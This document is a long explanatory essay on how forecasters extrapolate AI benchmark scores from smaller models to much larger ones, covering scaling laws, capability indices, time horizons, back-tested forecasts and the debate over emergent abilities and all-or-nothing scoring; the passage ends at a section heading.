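# Whether benchmark trends understate what much larger AI systems can do

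## What is being extrapolated, and four ways it could fall short

Forecasters often predict what future AI systems will do by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past models' scores on standard tests and extending it to models not yet built. People have argued about this practice since at least 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Some researchers think these curves underestimate much larger systems, because scaling up brings sudden gains and new kinds of ability that current tests don't measure. Others worry that test scores overstate what AI can do, and that it performs much worse in ordinary work than the scores suggest.

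### The basic quantities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A driving test is similar. Candidates drive on similar roads and the examiner marks the same list of faults, so the results can be compared, but they reveal little about how anyone drives on ice. *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy on AI tests likewise reveals little about why a model succeeds or where it will fail. A benchmark is also informative only within a range of ability. Models that cannot do the task at all score at the floor, and once the best models come close to full marks, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish them.

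Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the hardware performs them. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, an essay on AI policy, gives figures for GPT-3 of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

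Algorithms improve, so training with the same number of operations achieves more than it used to. Effective compute adjusts for this. If a new training method reaches a given result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP using that method counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, averaged over held-out text that it did not train on. Anyone can play the game at home by covering a newspaper column with a card and guessing each word before uncovering it. The formula is

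L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i, and N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at nine tenths the loss is 0.11. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e^L, so "log-perplexity" and loss are two names for one number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, put OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, with later models below 0.8. Those values depend on OpenAI's choice of test text, so they allow no direct comparison with another company's.

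A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. A common form is L(C) = E + a × C^(−b), where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss above E by the same fraction, so each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, without the E term and with an exponent of about 0.076 for model size. Under that formula, a model with ten times the parameters has 16% less loss, and one with a hundred times has 30% less, provided that training data does not run short.

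A law of this kind predicts only loss. To predict the score on a downstream task, meaning any task other than next-token prediction, researchers must fit a second function that maps loss to score.

### Two scales that outlast single tests

Benchmarks saturate, so a curve fitted to any one of them soon runs out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41. A model rates as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but a statistical fit can solve for both at once. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

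expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and no longer compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute.

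The result of extending a test's curve depends heavily on its slope. Two of the component tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, and its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

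The time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is how long the task takes a person; the AI usually finishes much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. By May 2026 they were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's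 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

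### Size and the calendar

A forecaster can plot any of these scores against compute or loss, or against release date. Extending the first kind of curve gives a forecast of what a larger model would do if its makers built it in the same way. Extending a curve based on release dates gives a forecast for next year's models, whatever goes into them. That forecast includes the effects of higher spending, better algorithms and new methods of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

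Effective compute can grow much faster than raw compute. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and also learns, every year, to get the same result from a third of the operations. Its effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches 100 times its starting level in a little over two years, while its raw compute takes more than four. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

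In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted 13 OpenAI models by date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. The faster fall doesn't establish that scaling started to work better, because the chart plots loss against time. A jump in spending or a better training recipe would also steepen the line, without changing how much each extra operation lowers loss.

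Scores can also climb while loss barely changes. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI values of 130, 133 and 140. Those scores rise over time, but a curve from loss to capability could not have predicted the differences between them. The best ECI score on record also began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

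So a forecast of progress over time can be wrong without telling us whether trends understate what larger models can do. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the historical doubling rate of time horizons and got somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that even a more generous guess of 24 hours had been much too conservative. Because the forecast did not take compute into account, its failure cannot show that larger models do better than curves fitted to smaller ones predict.

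From here on, "much larger" means at least a hundred times the training compute of the biggest model in the fitted data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take just under four years at that pace if training runs grew at the same rate. That is a long way to extend any curve. For a related reason, METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to the growth of time horizons over the years, because when only the lower part of the S is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

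### Four claims under one name

"Benchmark trends understate much larger systems" can mean four things, and any one of them can be true while the rest are false.

The most modest claim is that **scores on an existing benchmark will beat the fitted curve**. For example, models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP might score from 20% to 45% on a chemistry exam. The curve might predict 62% at 10^26 FLOP, and the new model might get 81%. A single miss proves little, since some forecasts will miss by chance. The claim is wrong if, over many benchmarks, the larger models score within the forecast's stated error range and fall below the forecast about as often as above it.

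A forecast can also fall short because it uses the wrong curve. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ECI of 130 should score about 4% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 140 should score about 25%. A straight line through those two points gives 46% at 150, but the formula gives 72%. A forecaster who used the straight line would mistake this expected progress for a sudden jump.

A bolder claim is that **a task on which models now score near zero will be solved suddenly**. Suppose models of four successive sizes score 0% or 1% at rebuilding a railway timetable after a bridge closes, and a fifth, much larger model scores 70%. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' scores. The claim would be refuted for this task if models of intermediate sizes scored 5%, 20% and 45%. It would also be refuted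 if a finer measure, such as partial credit for each train correctly placed, had been rising all along and could have been used to predict the size at which models succeed. The claim would also be wrong if larger models kept scoring near zero.

Erdil (2025) makes a similar distinction in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, arguing that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do at all. A straight line through near-zero scores in robotics or remote office work could put success decades or centuries away, which Erdil considers plainly unreasonable.

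The third claim is that **larger systems will have abilities that no existing benchmark measures**. For example, a future system might be able to listen to the machinery of an unfamiliar factory and tell which part will fail next month. No benchmark tests this, so there is no score that could rise above the floor or exceed its projected trend. Erdil cites a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and could not do, which left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an ability missing from the table could still have had a benchmark. The table also left out reading comprehension, for which Stanford researchers released a widely used benchmark that same year.

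This claim is the hardest to refute, because a system may always have an ability that nobody has discovered yet. To make it testable, testers could record every existing benchmark before training starts, then probe the finished system freely for a year and list each notable thing it can do. If the old benchmarks already covered everything on the list, the claim was false for that system.

Finally, **scores may stay on trend but understate the practical effects of the improvement**. For example, an agent might handle an insurance claim in 50 steps, all of which must be correct. Suppose its accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99.8%, exactly as forecast. If errors are independent, the share of claims it completes without a mistake rises from 36% to 90%, and the insurer can reorganise the office around it. Evidence from real work would count against this if hours saved, or jobs handed over without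 checking, grew no faster than they did after earlier score gains of the same size.

Some of the existing workplace evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because they depend on a conversion from ECI to time horizon, but gaps this large are hard to reconcile with the view that benchmark scores understate what AI can do.

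### Why the distinction matters

An economic forecaster who considers only the tasks AI can do today is in effect assuming that scores now at the floor will stay there and that no new abilities will appear. Erdil makes this criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. If the only problem were scores rising above their projected curves, a better curve and wider error bars would fix such a forecast. Tasks at the floor need a different method, such as reasoning from how much computation and data a human brain uses to learn the same thing.

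The warning a safety team gets depends on how a dangerous ability shows up in benchmark scores. If the score climbs predictably, a company can decide beforehand which safeguards must be ready at which score. If the score stays at its lowest level and then rises suddenly, the company needs to test at closely spaced points during training. If no benchmark measures the ability, people will find it only by searching without a fixed list. If models with ordinary scores have larger practical effects than expected, the warning will come from records of use after release.

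Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and hold each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This works to the extent that a given loss corresponds to known abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which raises capability but barely changes loss. Even so, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. The European Union's AI Act currently uses training compute, placing extra requirements on the providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier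 AI Model Count*.

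## How benchmark scores are predicted from smaller models

Until a model has been trained, forecasters have to predict its benchmark scores from smaller models, usually in two steps. They predict its loss from its size and its amount of training data, then use a second curve to turn that loss into an accuracy. Researchers have been checking such forecasts against real models for several years, and the results are the most direct evidence on whether larger models beat the curves fitted to smaller ones.

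### From size and data to loss

The scaling law in the previous section had only compute in it. A more detailed version separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the same irreducible loss as before, and the other two terms together make up the reducible loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022, alongside a model called Chinchilla, and the researcher Lukas Finnveden has used it in this form:

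reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.084 and the data term is 0.163, so the reducible loss is about 0.25. Most of this loss comes from the data term, so adding parameters without adding text would soon stop helping.

Suppose the developer now uses ten times the compute and splits the increase equally, so that N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The size term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, for a total of about 0.17. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the total to about 0.12, so a hundred times the compute halves the reducible loss.

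### From loss to accuracy

Accuracy needs some preparation before anyone can fit a curve to it. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets 25%, and mislabelled questions may hold even a perfect model to 95%. Forecasters therefore rescale the score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test where chance is 25% and the maximum is 95%, a model that gets 60% has a normalised score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. Both the chance level and the maximum may need to be estimated. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, estimated the chance level by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above human performance where a human score existed, and for translation he more or less guessed.

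The second step is an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, write it as

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where b is the floor, a is the distance from floor to ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. (k is negative, because accuracy rises as loss falls.) To continue the example with invented constants, let the midpoint be a reducible loss of 0.20 and k be −20, on a normalised scale from 0 to 100%. The three models above would then score about 28%, 62% and 82%. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 34 points and the next adds 20, although the loss has followed its power law all along.

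The trouble is finding the midpoint when every existing model sits well below it. Down there an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential, a × e^(k(x − x₀)), where x is now the logarithm of compute, x₀ is the midpoint and k is positive. Doubling the ceiling a and moving the midpoint a little to the right leaves that expression unchanged. Low scores therefore fit a curve that levels off at 50% just as well as one that goes on to 100%, as in this made-up case:

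| Compute | Curve with a 50% ceiling | Curve with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10× | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100× | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 1,000× | 25% | 33% |
| 10,000× | 44% | 79% |

Even on a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone shifts a score of 6% by most of a percentage point, so the first three rows are not enough to tell the two curves apart. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the ceiling and midpoint in advance, but the forecast is then only as accurate as those assumptions.

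### The forecast from GPT-3 and its follow-up

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) applied an early version of the method to the eight models of different sizes that OpenAI had tested for its GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. The extra training raised the small models' scores, so a plot of score against size would have understated the benefit of scale. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss.

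He also sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category the same weight. OpenAI's own average had turned upwards at the largest sizes, but it included ten arithmetic tests, on which GPT-3 had made a sudden jump. With equal weights, most of that upturn disappeared, and GPT-3 scored about as well as expected from the trend in smaller models' scores.

To predict scores beyond GPT-3, Finnveden drew straight lines and S-curves with the midpoint fixed at 50%. He guessed that the S-curves were more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores still seemed to be rising in a straight line while the S-curves would soon bend. He called this speculation and said it could go either way. He read the graphs as suggesting that near-maximum scores would require at least a thousand times more compute, and he would have been somewhat surprised if a hundred times more had been enough.

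Finnveden updated the forecast in 2023, first replacing the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues with the Chinchilla scaling law. The older law implied that developers should use extra compute mostly to add parameters, but under the Chinchilla law they could reach a lower loss with the same compute by increasing data and parameters at the same rate. This change made the forecast more optimistic even before Finnveden added any new models. The original forecast had therefore been too pessimistic about compute because of its first step, which predicted loss from compute, regardless of how good its curve from loss to accuracy was.

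He then added GPT-4, using Epoch AI's estimate that its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original forecast:

- It beat the curve on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that has nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles.
- It fell short on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and on DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic.
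- It scored as expected on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events.

GPT-4's average score was right on trend. Finnveden found this slightly disappointing, because better algorithms and fine-tuning should have lifted it above a curve based on compute alone.

This was a fairly easy test. Four nearly saturated benchmarks left little room for scores far above the predictions. The curves also drew on PaLM, a 2022 Google model trained with roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so GPT-4 used only about eight times as much training compute as the largest model in the fit.

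### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports a broader test, covering 36 model sizes across 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI back-tested its predictions on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. For each, it hid the strongest models, fitted an S-curve to the rest and checked the curve's predictions for the hidden ones. The predictions for models with ten times the compute of those fitted were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for models with even more compute.

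Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than averages. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but its predictions for a minority were far off, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. Averages are easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the predictions for 25 tasks are each off by about 10 points in unrelated directions, the predicted average is off by only about 2.

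In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

The 39% figure probably makes prediction look harder than it is for someone fitting S-curves. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score lay on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed tasks that an S-curve described better as irregular. Some of the remaining irregularity came from testing models over a narrow range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses but a visible trend in another group with a wider range. Tasks whose scores fall with scale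 are harder to explain in these ways, and a forecaster who assumed steady improvement on them would have predicted scores that were too high.

The same study found that the choice of held-out text used to measure loss could reverse a result. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on one web corpus seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. It is therefore not safe to apply a curve relating loss to accuracy from one developer's data to another's.

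An average loss also hides how well a model predicts individual words. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts nearly every word moderately well and the other predicts most words very well and a few very badly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the individual token probabilities and the accuracies measured so far. The network used data from the first 20% of a training run to predict accuracy for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss.

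The S-curves' error was about four times as large on model families with different data and architectures as on new runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues plot one comparison in which the S-curves predicted too high a score for a model with 150 million parameters and too low a score for one with a billion. This would be expected if such curves underestimate larger models, but it is a single example, and going from 20% of a run to its end increases compute only fivefold.

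### Jumps of a hundredfold

Few published tests span the hundredfold gap in compute that counts as "much larger" here. The clearest is by Bhagia and colleagues, who trained 16 small "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, fitted both steps of the method, and predicted the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, the two larger models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. All the models had essentially the same architecture and training data, so they differed almost only in size and in how much data they were trained on.

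Averaged over eight benchmarks, the predictions missed by 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the misses were about 2 points or less. These are the signed results for the larger target:

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | −2.1 |
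| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | +11.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | +10.0 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | +0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | −3.5 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | +3.7 |

The model beat its forecast on six of the eight benchmarks, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat its own on the same six. A fair coin tossed eight times has about a one in seven chance of landing heads at least six times, so the count alone is weak evidence that the forecasts tend to be too low. On average, both models scored a little under 3 points above forecast, but nearly all of that comes from the two ARC sets, the easy and hard halves of one collection of science questions. Without them, the average gap is 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger.

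On ARC the two steps failed in the same direction. The first predicted too high a loss, and the second then gave too low an accuracy even for the right loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step methods are prone to this kind of compounding and propose to predict the normalised accuracy Q straight from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

They fitted this to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 points. The error was under 1 point on the hard half of ARC and largest, at 5.6 points, on grade-school maths problems. A "broken" scaling law, which lets the slope change partway along, had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points. These results are good, but they cover a much smaller increase in compute than the ladder's hundredfold jump, so they don't show that the direct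 formula would have worked over that range.

Long jumps also make the first step harder. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. That model is eight times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and needs about 60 times the compute if data grows at the same rate. But the fit depended heavily on tuning the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. The scaling law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but no law was visible when they tried only 4.

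Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. Only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Careless tuning therefore tends to make small models look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for larger models too optimistic.

The further a forecast extends beyond the data, the more it depends on E, the loss that remains however large the model gets, and small models provide very little information about E. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 training runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart beyond it. They had the same problem when they compared two positions for a normalisation layer, a component that rescales the numbers passing through a network. One design did better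 at every size they tested. When extended far enough, the curves put the other design ahead if each design had its own E, but kept the first ahead if both shared the same E.

### Using other test scores in place of compute

Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a single curve fitted to everyone's models is imprecise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) addressed this by predicting a model's score on one task from its scores on others. They collected results on eight standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. Three numbers per model, which roughly track general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within each family, the general measure rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

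The researchers then fitted S-curves from these numbers to harder tasks. For the standard test they used the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, and held back the 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, and for the two arithmetic tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter to make prediction harder. Their squared errors on the held-out models correspond to these typical misses:

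| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well. When fitted without the best-performing models, the method also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a collection of agent tasks to within about 1.5 points.

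This is limited evidence about much larger systems, because the forecaster needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, and nobody has those before the model exists. The study shows that abilities rise together in a regular way, including some that seem to appear abruptly when plotted against compute, but not how much a hundredfold increase in compute would change the standard scores.

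### When newer models beat the old curve at the same compute

A curve based on compute can also go out of date without anyone building a larger model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. Using thousands of models, they drew an S-curve that about 98% of models at each compute level fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

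Researchers fitted a curve to the scores of one period's models and counted how many of the next period's models scored above it. They expected about 2% to do so if nothing had changed. The share was within two percentage points of that on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. It was higher on the maths benchmark and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following benchmark.

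Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only at levels of compute that both covered, so this finding doesn't show whether a curve can be extended to larger models. But it does show how maths forecasts could be too low even if size has exactly the expected effect. Models fresh from pretraining also scored far below the curve in maths, while on the harder MMLU they were already close to it. Post-training therefore had much more to add in maths, and a curve drawn before developers improved post-training would miss that gain.

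### Whether the errors lean low

Extrapolation predicts average scores over many tasks to within a few points when compute increases by up to about tenfold, and there is no sign that larger models regularly score higher than predicted. GPT-4's scores were close to Finnveden's trend, some above it and some below. Epoch AI's headline figure of 6 points measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so it cannot show whether larger models tend to exceed predictions.

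When predictions extrapolate about a hundredfold from smaller models, the evidence leans slightly towards larger models doing better than predicted. But it comes mainly from one study that predicted scores for two models, and within that study mainly from ARC. GPT-4 also did better than predicted on ARC, so the study's result there looks less like chance, though it could be peculiar to those questions.

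This evidence weakly supports the modest claim that much larger models will beat the fitted curve on existing benchmarks. A forecaster planning for a hundredfold increase has more reason to widen the error bars than to raise the central estimate. For a single benchmark, error bars of at least 10 points either way would be sensible.

These methods apply only to tasks on which small models have already made some progress. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and Epoch AI found that a steep rise was hard to predict from weak models alone.

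## Sudden gains on single tasks, and whether the scoring rule creates them

The forecasts described so far relied on small models that had begun to score better than chance. On many tasks, though, small models score no better than chance even as they grow, and then a larger model does well. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real or whether the scoring rule creates them.

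### Jumps on record

The usual definition of an emergent ability, as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). These are three of the paper's examples:

- On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23.
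- On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10^22 FLOP, but scored well above chance at 3 to 5 × 10^23.
- On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models were at chance. PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

After GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM scored above chance without such a change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

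Some of these rises may be less abrupt than they look on the charts, because the models tested are far apart in compute. In the MMLU comparison, the two largest Chinchilla models differ 66-fold in compute and the two largest Gopher models (from DeepMind) differ 43-fold, with no data points in between. A score that rose steadily across either gap would produce the same two points as one that jumped suddenly in the middle.

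Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests written by many contributors. They classed 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. Every model failed another 45, and the remaining 40 fit none of these categories. A task's subject did little to predict its category. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from those subjects.

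Scores on a single task can jump as language models grow, even while their loss falls smoothly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model got 8% right and the 175-billion model 80%. In a family of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of programs that worked rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

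A model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. A model can improve greatly at addition without changing the average much, so a good scaling law for loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on a given task.

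### How all-or-nothing marking makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability of producing the right token is roughly e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. Call it p.
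3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors are independent, a model gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ.
4. When n is large, pⁿ stays near zero until p is high, and then rises steeply.
5. A short test records very low success rates as zero, and a shortage of large models hides the climb between one size and the next.

The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps, all of which must be right:

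| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If we counted only finished tasks, an improvement from 16 correct steps to nearly 20 would look like a useless system becoming a fairly reliable one. On a test of 100 such tasks, the weakest model also has a nearly one in three chance of finishing none and scoring exactly zero.

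Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even when the answer is a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a test that reports only whether a hidden score has passed a threshold, while the score itself rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right one a probability of 49%, but full marks at 51%.

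The premise about smooth loss is the most open to doubt. Scaling laws establish it for loss averaged over a broad body of text, but loss on a single task might behave differently, for the reason given in the weather comparison. The assumption that errors are independent is also an idealisation, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. Suppose a model gets every step wrong on a fifth of the problems and every step right on the rest. Its accuracy per step is 0.80, but it solves 80% of the problems, rather than the 1% expected if errors were independent. Real errors lie between these extremes, so the table exaggerates the jump for any task on which mistakes cluster.

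GPT-3's addition results allow a rough check of the scoring rule's effect. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the success rate. That gives below 0.22 for the models under 6 billion parameters, 0.43 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. This rise is still large, but it starts earlier and is much more gradual than the rise in the success rate from 1% to 80%. All-or-nothing marking therefore seems to explain a good part of the curve's shape, but not why the models got so much better at individual digits.

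### Marking the same answers in another way

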